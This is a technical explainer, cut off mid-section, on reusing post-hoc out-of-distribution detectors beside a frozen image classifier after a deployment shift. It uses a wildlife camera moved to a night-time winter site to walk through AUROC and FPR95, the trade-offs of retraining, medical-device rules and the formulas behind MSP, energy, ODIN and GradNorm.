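# Reusing out-of-distribution detectors in changed deployments without retraining the classifier

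## What an out-of-distribution detector is and what reusing one means

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that runs beside a classifier and flags inputs whose labels should not be trusted. It is needed because a classifier picks one label from a fixed list for every input. If the list contains only deer, boar and fox, it will label a photograph of a wolf or an empty snowfield as one of those three, sometimes with a high stated probability. The system usually sends a flagged input to a person or withholds its label.

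The "distribution" in the name is the one the training data came from. Inputs from it are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). For classifiers, most researchers draw the line by class, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). An input is ID if it belongs to one of the training classes and OOD otherwise.

Some detectors require the classifier to be trained in a special way, but a post-hoc detector works with a classifier that already exists. It computes a single number from the classifier's outputs or internal activations and doesn't change the classifier's weights (the numbers set by training). Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, divide detection methods into scoring rules for trained networks and changes to the training procedure. A post-hoc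 detector also doesn't change the labels of the inputs it accepts. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, describe a detector that slightly alters each image before scoring it, but the classifier still labels the original image.

The number is the score, written S(x) for an input x, and higher means more familiar. A cut-off value, the threshold λ, turns the score into a decision:

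accept x if S(x) ≥ λ; otherwise flag x.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) and *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) both use this convention. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for such detectors, uses the reverse, so a high score means the input is unfamiliar. Changing the sign of the score converts one convention into the other.

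Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a simple score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, the probability that the classifier assigns to its top label. If a photograph gets deer 0.90, boar 0.06 and fox 0.04, a detector with a threshold of 0.80 accepts the label "deer". If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the detector flags the photograph because 0.45 is below the threshold. The probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to work. Hendrycks and Gimpel found them misleading as measures of confidence but still useful for detection, because they tend to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. The detector needs a score that ranks inputs in roughly the right order and a threshold set at the right point in that ranking, and either can be wrong even when the other is right.

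### A camera moved to a winter site

For example, a wildlife camera might use a classifier trained on daytime photographs of deer, boar and fox. Its owners move the camera to a winter site, where it records at night in infrared and a wolf sometimes walks past. They do not retrain the classifier. We call this trained model already in use the source classifier.

A fox at the new site appears as a pale shape on a dark background, but its correct label is still "fox". This is covariate shift, in which inputs look different or a device records them differently, but their correct labels stay the same. In symbols, the distribution of images, P(x), changes while the distribution of labels given an image, P(y | x), does not.

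The wolf is an example of semantic shift, a change that brings in new classes, because no label on the classifier's list is right for it. Papers define this kind of shift differently. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, call it concept shift and first define it as the reverse of covariate shift, so that P(y | x) changes and P(x) does not. They then relax the second condition to "approximately the same", because new content in photographs rarely leaves the distribution of images unchanged. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky require only that the new labels and the training labels do not overlap. This condition suits the wolf better, because a site with wolves cannot produce quite the same distribution of photographs as a site without them.

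The two shifts can occur alone or together:

| | Old conditions (day) | New conditions (night) |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | fox by day: ordinary ID | fox at night: shifted ID |
| New class | wolf by day: OOD | wolf at night: shifted OOD |

Papers often abbreviate shifted ID and shifted OOD to csID and csOOD, with "cs" for covariate-shifted. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that in a real deployment the same conditions affect both groups, and the surroundings limit what can appear. A self-driving car may encounter an unknown type of vehicle, but not a satellite image. At the winter site, night falls on both foxes and wolves. Telling them apart is then harder than telling a daytime fox from a night-time wolf, because the detector can't rely on darkness to separate them. Researchers disagree on whether a detector should ever flag the night-time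 fox. The common convention counts it as ID, just as a blurry dog is still a dog in an example from Zhang and colleagues.

Every part of this example occurs in field data. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used images from twenty camera traps and found that animal classifiers generalised poorly to locations absent from training. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) added the second difficulty, a new region whose species list differs from the one in training. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how seasons, weather, plant growth and migration change both the backgrounds and the animals even at a fixed site.

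*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), a study of a camera-trap alert system, found that the most frequent errors were between species of similar build, such as spotted hyenas labelled as jackals, often in night-time infrared images. In *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues address the problem that species classifiers label unknown animals as known ones, often with too much confidence. They tested detectors on animals that look like the five their classifier recognises: buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino. These look-alikes included cheetahs and giraffes, whose coats can resemble a leopard's in some light.

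The same structure appears in medical imaging. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) uses a classifier that finds COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source. It counts chest X-rays from other hospitals or machines as shifted ID and includes bone X-rays among its OOD images.

### Measuring a ranking: AUROC and FPR95

Here are ten invented scores for the camera, from most to least familiar. Six photographs show known classes and four show wolves.

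| Photograph | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deer, day | ID | 97 |
| Boar, day | ID | 94 |
| Fox, day | ID | 91 |
| Deer, night | shifted ID | 82 |
| Wolf A, night | shifted OOD | 78 |
| Boar, night | shifted ID | 70 |
| Wolf B, night | shifted OOD | 61 |
| Fox, night | shifted ID | 55 |
| Wolf C, night | shifted OOD | 40 |
| Wolf D, night | shifted OOD | 30 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. It is 100% for a perfect ranking and 50% on average for random scoring. Six known animals and four wolves make 24 pairs. The three daytime animals and the night-time deer each outscore all four wolves, which gives 16 correct pairs. The night-time boar outscores three wolves and the night-time fox outscores two, so 21 of the 24 pairs are correct and the AUROC is 87.5%.

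FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only six ID photographs, the detector must accept all six to reach 95%, so the threshold must drop to 55, the score of the night-time fox. The detector then also accepts wolves A and B, two of the four OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 50%.

Both numbers depend on which photographs count as ID. If only the three daytime animals count, AUROC rises to 100% and FPR95 falls to zero, though no score has changed. If only the three night-time animals count, AUROC drops to 75%. The first calculation, which counted day and night animals together, is a full-spectrum evaluation, meaning that it treats shifted known-class inputs as ID alongside ordinary ones. The results also depend on the choice of OOD inputs, so benchmarks often separate near-OOD inputs,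 which come from new classes and are hard to tell from the known ones, from far-OOD inputs, which are easy to tell apart. For this camera, a wolf would be near-OOD and a page of handwritten digits far-OOD.

FPR95 depends on which class is called positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. In the table, catching all four wolves takes a threshold just above 78, which also flags the boar and the fox at night. That makes FPR95 2 out of 6, or 33%, compared with 50% under the definition above. AUROC doesn't have this ambiguity, because swapping the two classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show.

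AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing scores but a poor guide to what a working detector will do. Suppose the owners had used daytime photographs to set the threshold at 90. At the winter site, the detector would flag every wolf, but also every deer, boar and fox. Its false rejection rate, the share of ID inputs it flags, would be 100% among the night-time animals, even though the ranking is far better than chance.

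False alarms are a bigger problem when unknown animals are rare. If one photograph in a thousand shows a wolf and the detector flags only 5% of the known animals, the owners look through about fifty false alarms for each photograph of a wolf.

### What can stay fixed

A classifier with a post-hoc detector attached has four parts that its owners can keep or replace:

- **The classifier's weights**, which determine the label and also the activations that the detector reads.
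- **The score formula**, including its settings, such as which layer to read. Some settings come from tuning on example OOD data. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) notes that some detectors even carry a separate set of weights for each OOD dataset used in fitting.
- **The stored statistics**, quantities that the detector keeps from the training data. They may be the average activations for each class, covariances (how activations vary together), a bank of training examples or a level at which to clip large activations. Some formulas need none.
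- **The threshold**, a single number, which the owners usually choose so that the detector accepts some fixed share of familiar images.

Software such as pytorch-ood separates a detector's formula from its statistics. The library's *Detectors* page lists which methods need fitting and which can score inputs immediately. According to *Source code for pytorch_ood.api*, fitting usually uses the training dataset. Two detectors with the same name and formula can therefore behave differently if their statistics differ.

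The stored statistics depend on the classifier's weights because they describe activations those weights produced. If the owners retrain the classifier, the old class averages no longer show where deer and boar activations fall, so the owners have to recompute the averages and choose a new threshold. Keeping the weights fixed lets the owners keep the other parts. Some detectors also have an update rule, a procedure for changing the statistics or the threshold while the system runs.

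### Three things called reuse

"Reusing a detector" can mean three different operations, and they keep different parts:

| Operation | Weights | Formula | Statistics | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known formula on a new classifier | new | same | computed afresh | chosen afresh |
| Fitted detector carried over unchanged | same | same | same | same |
| Fitted detector carried over with changes | same | same | same or updated | same or new |

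Researchers most often reuse a detector by applying a known formula to a new classifier. Muthivhi and colleagues tried existing detection methods on classifiers built from four pretrained image models. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 formulas on 56 classifiers that share one architecture but differ in training. Such studies can show whether a formula is worth trying on a given model, but their results don't transfer reliably to other settings. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, compared detectors for models that match images to written class names. They found that the ranking of detectors reverses when either the known classes or the model changes, and they advise checking a detector again after either change. *SABRE* (2026), which also studied image-and-text models, found no single post-hoc detector reliable across its test domains. Because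 these studies compute new statistics and a new threshold for every classifier, they provide little evidence about how a detector fitted in summer daylight would perform if left unchanged through winter nights.

When the owners move the camera to a different tree, the fitted detector is reused unchanged by default. All four parts stay the same and only the photographs change. A direct test would fix the statistics and the threshold on daytime images, then count the known animals flagged and the wolves accepted at the winter site. Benchmark figures usually cover only part of this. A full-spectrum evaluation can keep the old statistics, but AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and FPR95 is measured at a new threshold set from the test images labeled ID. A good FPR95 at night therefore doesn't show that the daytime threshold works at night.

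Carrying the detector over with a new threshold or updated statistics requires either some labelled photographs from the new site or an assumption about what its unlabelled photographs contain. Lee and colleagues' detector relies heavily on the new site's images. It keeps the classifier frozen, uses no training data while running, and estimates two reference points from the incoming images, one for known classes and one for new ones. Test results for such a method depend on the stream of images as much as on the formula. Their main tests put equal numbers of known-class and new-class images in every batch, with other proportions in an appendix, whereas a camera in winter may go weeks between photographs of wolves.

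Without labels, the detector must also use its own scores to sort the images before learning from them, so wrongly accepting one wolf as familiar can make it more likely to accept others. Test-time adaptation, the broader practice of adjusting a model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, often changes the classifier's weights as well. If only the detector changes, a mistaken update can alter which photographs it flags for the owners, but not the label the classifier gives each one.

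## The case for leaving the classifier unchanged

The owners of the wildlife camera could instead retrain their classifier on photographs from the winter site. Retraining could improve its labels for night-time foxes and add "wolf" to its list, and a detector can do neither. Researchers who favour attaching a detector argue that this takes less computing, needs less access to data and weights, preserves accuracy on the known classes, and lets the owners swap detectors freely. The owners may also avoid having to validate a changed model.

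Published comparisons usually test post-hoc detectors against training methods that make unfamiliar inputs easier to spot. They rarely test retraining the classifier on images from a new site.

### Computing cost

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, timed both kinds of method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Thirteen post-hoc detectors took between 56 and 1,113 seconds each, while methods that train the classifier in a special way took between 2,373 and 34,453 seconds (nearly ten hours). The post-hoc times exclude training the classifier. This is the right comparison for a camera that already has a classifier, but much of the gap disappears for a new system, which needs a classifier trained either way.

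Leaving the classifier unchanged saves more computation as the model and dataset grow. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues could not run three of the training methods on their hardware. But retraining doesn't always mean starting from scratch: for training methods without published weights, they trained an existing classifier for 30 more passes through the data.

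How often conditions change also matters. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, point out that retraining from scratch whenever new data arrive takes a lot of resources and is impractical where they are limited. The case for avoiding retraining is therefore much stronger for a camera that moves every month than for one that moves once.

### Access to training data and weights

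An organisation that bought its classifier may have neither the training data nor permission to change the weights. Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, describe this as normal in medical imaging. A developer usually can't ship its training images to a hospital with the model, because the collection is too large, private or commercially valuable.

This is a good argument against retraining at the hospital, but it also rules out some post-hoc detectors, such as KNN. This nearest-neighbour detector compares each input with stored features (internal activations) of the training images, and Wagner and colleagues note that a developer may be unable to share those features either. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) lists not needing the original training data as an advantage of post-hoc detectors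 in general, but this is true only of some, such as the top-probability score, and not of KNN.

One solution is to build the detector from the classifier's own weights. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, find the main directions in the weights of the final layer and score an input by how much of its feature vector lies along them. On ImageNet-1K, their detector, ClaFR, averaged 89.32% AUROC over five OOD datasets, against 83.87% for KNN. However, they trained that classifier with a loss that pulls images of the same class together, so the result may not hold for an ordinary classifier. On a smaller network with published weights, the lead was smaller (83.63% against 81.89%).

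Wagner and colleagues leave the training data with the developer. For each new scan, the hospital and the developer jointly train a network to distinguish that scan from the training images, exchanging only network parameters. A scan that resembles the training images is harder to separate from them, so the number of training rounds serves as the score. This takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per scan, which might be fast enough for a biopsy but not for a camera that takes images in quick succession.

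An owner who uses a classifier through an online service that returns only probabilities has no access to its weights. The owner can still compute the top-probability score but cannot use detectors that need internal features.

### Accuracy on the known classes

Zhang and colleagues found that most special training methods lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet-1K, the standard classifier labelled 76.18% of images correctly, and one trained with LogitNorm, a method that rescales the classifier's outputs during training, labelled 76.45% correctly. Some methods did much more harm. On CIFAR-100, for example, a method called CSI cut accuracy from 77.25% to 61.60%.

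Training on new data without the old data is riskier, because a network tends to lose what it learned earlier. Gupta and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten batches of ten classes and trained classifiers on them one at a time. A classifier that could revisit all earlier images ended with an average accuracy of 70.50%, while BiC, the strongest of the methods with limited access to old images, ended with 45.20%. The camera is a milder case, since most of its classes stay the same, but forgetting is still a risk for owners who no longer have the daytime photographs.

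A post-hoc detector avoids the problem only if the system still takes its labels from the unchanged classifier. OpenMax, for instance, replaces the classifier's final probability step. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, its accuracy was 56.1%, while most other post-hoc methods kept the original 77.1%. If the system withholds the label of every flagged image, the owners also lose a correct label with each false alarm on a correctly labelled fox, even though the classifier is as accurate as before.

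### Rules on changing a reviewed system

Changing the model in a medical device can mean a new official review, but whether the weights have changed is not the deciding criterion under either US or EU rules.

In the United States, the manufacturer of a device cleared through the common 510(k) route must file a new premarket notification before making a major change to the device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness (21 CFR 807.81). Adding a detector to a chest X-ray classifier could count as a change that affects safety or effectiveness, because the detector affects which results a doctor sees.

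Manufacturers can get some changes authorised in advance. The Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how to include a plan for future changes in an application to the agency. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer needs no new application for each change it covers, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* describes the plans as a route for significant modifications. A manufacturer with a suitable plan might therefore be able to retrain the classifier without a new application, while one without a plan might have to submit an application just to add a detector.

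The EU AI Act has a similar structure. Under Article 43, a high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a "substantial modification", even if the same organisation goes on using it. Recital 128 describes the trigger as any change that may affect compliance, or a change of intended purpose. Its examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture, neither of which has to involve the weights.

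Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn in use don't count as substantial if the provider determined them beforehand and documented them at the first assessment. It is unclear whether a frozen classifier with a self-updating detector "continues to learn", so a provider planning such updates has good reason to document them from the start. These requirements probably don't apply to the wildlife camera. According to a 2026 regulation on EUR-Lex, the term "safety component", which is one route into the high-risk category, should cover only systems that could harm people's health and safety or property.

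Leaving the classifier unchanged saves some testing. It still gives the same image the same label, so earlier accuracy tests remain valid for the conditions they covered, and testers can concentrate on the detector. They still need new accuracy tests for the winter site, because daytime tests don't establish accuracy at night.

### Detection quality with and without retraining

These savings matter little if the attached detector misses many more wolves. The broadest comparison is OpenOOD v1.5, in which Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods. Its four standard benchmarks use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of ImageNet as their ID datasets. Two more benchmarks are full-spectrum versions of the ImageNet ones. Most detectors' near-OOD AUROC is more than ten points lower on the full-spectrum version of ImageNet-1K than on the standard version.

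On ImageNet-1K, the ID test set has 45,000 images. The near-OOD group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-OOD group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Because the 1,000 classes are so varied, Zhang and colleagues could not cleanly decide by meaning which datasets were "near", so they grouped them by how well detectors performed on them.

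They also chose each detector's settings using a separate set of images, which shared no OOD classes with the test set. Some earlier papers had tuned their detectors on the test images, which makes results look better than they are.

The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC for four methods. MSP uses the classifier's highest class probability as its score. ASH is a post-hoc method that removes a large share of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

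| Method | Special training? | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | no | 88.03% / 90.73% | 76.02% / 85.23% |
| KNN | no | 90.64% / 92.96% | 71.10% / 90.18% |
| ASH | no | 75.27% / 78.49% | 78.17% / 95.74% |
| LogitNorm | yes | 92.33% / 96.74% | 74.62% / 91.54% |

ASH beats LogitNorm on ImageNet-1K and loses to it by 17 points or more on CIFAR-10, but this pair exaggerates the difference between the two approaches. Among methods that don't train on example OOD images, the best specially trained method beats the best post-hoc detector on CIFAR-10 by about two points on near-OOD images and three on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, the best post-hoc detector leads by about two and four points. Post-hoc detectors differ much more from each other. On CIFAR-10, ASH does about 13 points worse than the simple MSP score, the oldest detector in the table, so an owner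 who chose ASH for its ImageNet results could end up with a worse detector than MSP.

The ImageNet-1K results may also be an unfair test of the training methods. They come from single runs, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these methods might need larger models or longer training. Training on example OOD images can also help if the examples resemble the OOD images the detector will receive. One such method, Outlier Exposure, had the highest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 (88.30%) because its training images were similar to one of the test sets.

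In Wagner and colleagues' 2025 comparison on medical images, special training generally did better, but its advantage varied by measure and dataset. Across skin photographs, chest X-rays and breast ultrasounds, CIDER and PALM, which both change how the classifier learns its features, averaged 74.0% and 68.6% AUROC. The same type of distance score on ordinary features averaged 63.0%, and the best post-hoc detector, ViM, averaged 64.9%. CIDER's lead over ViM nearly disappeared on FPR95, where lower is better (71.6% against 73.4%). On a fourth dataset, of tissue samples, PALM and ViM were almost level on near-OOD images, at 64.5% and 64.1%, though PALM led on far-OOD images.

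The OOD images in the first three datasets contained rulers, pacemakers or written annotations. A skin lesion next to a ruler still belongs to a known class, so these tests measure how well a detector finds unusual objects more than how well it finds new classes.

Owners who can retrain the classifier can combine the two approaches. AugMix is a training method that mixes each image with altered copies of itself, and its designers did not intend it for OOD detection. When Zhang and colleagues applied ASH to a classifier trained with AugMix, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K rose from 78.17% to 82.16%, the highest in their benchmark. Classification accuracy also rose, from 76.18% to 77.63%. This is probably the best evidence against leaving the classifier unchanged when its owners can retrain it.

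### Swapping one detector for another

Yang and colleagues note that post-hoc detectors are easy to add to an existing system and work with many architectures and training procedures. The camera's owners could replace ASH with KNN without changing any labels. Being able to switch is useful because no method in OpenOOD v1.5 came first on every benchmark.

To tell which detector works better at the winter site, the owners usually need labelled photographs of both known and unknown animals. Without these photographs, they have to rely on published rankings, which can reverse from one dataset to another. A detector may also run on a new architecture but perform badly, as ASH does on vision transformers.

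If the owners later retrain the classifier, simple detectors are easier to keep using. When Gupta and colleagues tested detectors on classifiers trained batch by batch, scores computed directly from the classifier's outputs were the most reliable. OpenMax and the Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance from stored class averages, did much worse in almost every setting, even though the researchers refitted the detectors after each batch.

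### Running time, memory, privacy and attacks

Retraining happens once, but a detector adds computation for every image. Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images. MSP and a few others added almost no time, while ASH and KNN were among those that could increase running time by orders of magnitude. Some special training methods, including CIDER, were also slow at inference, so retraining doesn't guarantee a fast detector.

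KNN's running time depends on the size of the training set. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, Yang and colleagues report that a full run took 85 seconds with KNN and 77 with MSP. On a much larger set, Wang and colleagues measured about 8.26 milliseconds per image for KNN and 0.012 for ClaFR. At those speeds, KNN would take about 2.3 hours to process a million images, and ClaFR would take 12 seconds.

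Memory use follows the same pattern. Wang and colleagues report about 20 GiB of storage for KNN, which is a lot to install beside a camera in a forest, and 12 MiB for ClaFR. The KNN figure is large because 1.2 million training images with 2,048 feature values each make about 2.5 billion numbers, which take up roughly 20 gigabytes at eight bytes per number.

Zhang and colleagues warn that detectors such as KNN, which rely on stored features of the training images, are also vulnerable to attacks that extract private information. A hospital that can't release its scans should therefore be careful about releasing a detector built from them.

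A detector also gives an attacker another target besides the classifier, and Zhang and colleagues note that existing detectors are easy to compromise. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors on images they had altered to mislead the classifier. They judged all 16 inadequate, and only the two based on Mahalanobis distance partly detected the altered images. Post-hoc detectors are meant for unfamiliar inputs that arrive by accident, so owners who expect deliberate tampering need other defences.

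### When the classifier itself is poor

Gupta and colleagues stress that a post-hoc detector can't correct what the classifier got wrong in training. For example, the ImageNet-1K classifier in OpenOOD v1.5 had an accuracy of 76.18% on ordinary images but 54.35% once the test included shifted ones, and no choice of post-hoc detector would change either number. Retraining with AugMix raised the second number slightly, to 57.46%.

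If the camera's classifier mislabels 400 of every 1,000 known animals at night, even a detector that flagged exactly those 400 would only pass them to the owners to label by hand. Real detectors do worse because they score how familiar an image looks, not whether its label is right.

Good detection also doesn't show that the classifier is accurate. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, classifiers trained with a method called LwF had an average accuracy of about 45%, compared with roughly 60% for another method, DynamicER, but the detectors had a higher AUROC on the LwF classifiers. Before deciding to keep the classifier, the camera's owners should label a sample of winter photographs and check the classifier's accuracy on them.

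## How the main scores are computed and what they store

A post-hoc detector can read a classifier at several points between the image and the label. The network first turns the image into a feature vector h, a list of activations. In ResNet-50, an image network that many detector papers use, h has 2,048 entries. The final layer multiplies h by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b, called biases. This gives one number per class, the logit:

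z = Wh + b

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For class c,

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The final layer and softmax both lose information. In the wildlife camera's classifier, the final layer reduces 2,048 activations to three logits, so very different feature vectors can produce the same logits. Softmax keeps the gaps between the logits but loses their overall level, so adding 5 to all three changes none of the probabilities. Moving from day to night can affect the features, the level and the gaps by different amounts, so how much a detector's performance suffers depends on which of them it uses.

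### Scores from the outputs

Three common scores need only the classifier's outputs and store nothing from the training data:

MSP(x) = max_c p_c

MaxLogit(x) = max_c z_c

Energy(x) = log Σ_c exp(z_c)

Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability (MSP) score is the classifier's highest class probability for an input. It relies on familiar inputs getting higher values than unfamiliar ones. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91%, but AUROC was still 90% because real digits usually scored even higher. A covariate shift breaks this assumption when it makes the classifier less certain about a known animal. For example, a blurred fox can get a low MSP even if the classifier correctly labels it "fox".

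MSP also falls when several known classes look alike, because the softmax splits the probability among them. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit to avoid this. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, it made almost no difference (90.22% AUROC against 90.08% for MSP). On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, it raised AUROC from 79% to 83% with photographs of places as the OOD images.

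*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score, also called log-sum-exp. In the paper's convention, energy is the negative of the formula above, so familiar inputs have low energy. The score behaves like a smoothed maximum logit. It is always slightly higher than the top logit, and the difference grows as other logits approach the top one. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, its average FPR95 was 33.01%, compared with 51.04% for MSP, although its AUROC was lower than MSP's on two of the six OOD datasets. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, gives the usual reason for preferring energy: it keeps the absolute size of the logits, which softmax discards.

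Maximum logit and energy both rely on familiar inputs producing larger logits. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training encourages this because it raises the logit of the correct class. But the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, which both scores depend on. It also doesn't guarantee any particular level for an infrared photograph of a fox if the training set contained no such photographs.

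### A three-class example

Suppose the camera's classifier produces these logits for a fox by day, a fox at night and a wolf at night:

| Photograph | Logits (fox, deer, boar) | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, day | 6, 2, 1 | 0.98 | 6.0 | 6.02 |
| Fox, night | 3, 1, 0.5 | 0.82 | 3.0 | 3.20 |
| Wolf, night | 3.2, 2.8, 0.1 | 0.58 | 3.2 | 3.74 |

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranks both foxes above the wolf. Maximum logit and energy rank the wolf above the night-time fox, so any threshold on either score that accepts this fox also accepts the wolf.

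At night, the fox's logits are half as large. "Fox" still leads the other two classes by 2 and 2.5, which gives it a probability of 0.82, but its logit has fallen from 6 to 3. The wolf's top logit is 3.2, so the wolf has a slightly higher maximum-logit score than the fox.

Energy makes the wolf's lead larger. Liu and colleagues show how the three scores are related, which in the notation used here is

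Energy = MaxLogit − log MSP

The second term is small when one class's logit is far above the rest and large when the top two logits are close. It adds 0.20 to the night-time fox's top logit and 0.54 to the wolf's. The classifier splits the wolf's probability between "fox" and "deer", which lowers its MSP and raises its energy score.

These logits are invented. They show that the failure is possible but not how often it happens, and other logits would produce the opposite result. Suppose the classifier gives logits of 6, 5.8 and 1 to a daytime photograph of an animal that could be a fox or a deer. The photograph's MSP is only 0.55, below the wolf's, but its energy is 6.60, well above the wolf's. Liu and colleagues give a real pair of images for which energy is more useful. Their classifier gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to an unfamiliar image of a house number,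 while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

### ODIN: temperature and a small change to the image

ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, adds two steps to MSP. It divides all the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax:

S(x; T) = max_c exp(z_c/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

It also moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises this score:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S(x; T))

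Here ∇_x is the gradient with respect to the image, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. The detector runs the image through the network, calculates the gradient and alters the pixels. It then runs the altered image through the network and takes S(x̃; T) as the score.

A high temperature makes the probabilities nearly equal, which seems an odd way to improve a score. Liang and colleagues explain it with an approximation. When T is large, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others:

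Gap(x) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{c ≠ top} (z_top − z_c)

where K is the number of classes. In the camera example, the gaps are 4.5 for the fox by day, 2.25 for the fox at night and 1.75 for the wolf. At T = 1,000 and without altering the pixels, the corresponding scores are 0.3343, 0.3338 and 0.3337. They are in the right order, but the threshold would need at least four decimal places.

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the average gap itself as a score, called LogitGap, which needs no temperature and only the logits from a single pass. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither LogitGap nor MSP. When all the logits shrink by the same factor, LogitGap, unlike MSP, falls in proportion, so it still depends on a known animal's top logit staying well above the others under the new conditions.

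The change to the pixels raises log S by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Liang and colleagues found that these gradients tend to be larger for ID images than for OOD images with the same initial score, so the change widens the gap between the two groups' scores. Darkness or blur could remove this difference in gradients if it makes the network's output less sensitive to the pixels of a known animal. The value of ε is also defined on a particular pixel scale, so the same change could be relatively large in a low-contrast infrared photograph.

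On one CIFAR-10 classifier, with TinyImageNet images as OOD, ODIN's two steps together reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. ODIN stores no training statistics, but its temperature and ε have to be chosen. Liang and colleagues chose them using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, trying ten temperatures and 21 values of ε. They report that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that this procedure gives a separate ε for every OOD dataset, and proposes a way to choose ε without OOD images. Choosing ε this way suits the camera better, because its owners don't know which new animals will appear.

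### GradNorm: a score from the weights' gradients

GradNorm also uses a gradient, but with respect to the weights. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare the classifier's probabilities with a uniform distribution, in which each of the K classes has probability 1/K. They then calculate how a small change in each final-layer weight would alter that divergence, and add up the absolute values. The detector never applies these changes, so the classifier stays the same.

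The result simplifies to a product:

GradNorm(x) = (1/K) · U · V

U = Σ_i |h_i|

V = Σ_c |1 − K · p_c|

The score is the product of U, the total size of the activations, and V, a measure of how unequal the probabilities are. Computing it therefore takes an ordinary pass through the network and no gradients. On an ImageNet-1K classifier, U alone had an average AUROC of 74.65%, V alone 81.66% and their product 86.31%.

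GradNorm relies on familiar images having both larger activations and more unequal probabilities. In the camera example, V is 3.85 for the fox by day, 2.93 for the fox at night and 1.84 for the wolf, which is the right order. But if the fox's logits halved at night because its activations halved, its U halved too. The wolf then scores higher than the night-time fox if the wolf's U is more than about 79% of the daytime fox's. Huang and colleagues say they designed the score for inputs that the classifier shouldn't label, not for covariate shift, where they expect the classifier to keep labelling correctly.

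### ReAct, ASH and SCALE: changing the activations

Another group of detectors alters the feature vector, passes it through the final layer again and computes a score, usually energy, from the new logits.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, noticed that OOD images often produce a few very large activations, which inflate the logits. Their detector clips every activation at a level c:

h̄_i = min(h_i, c)

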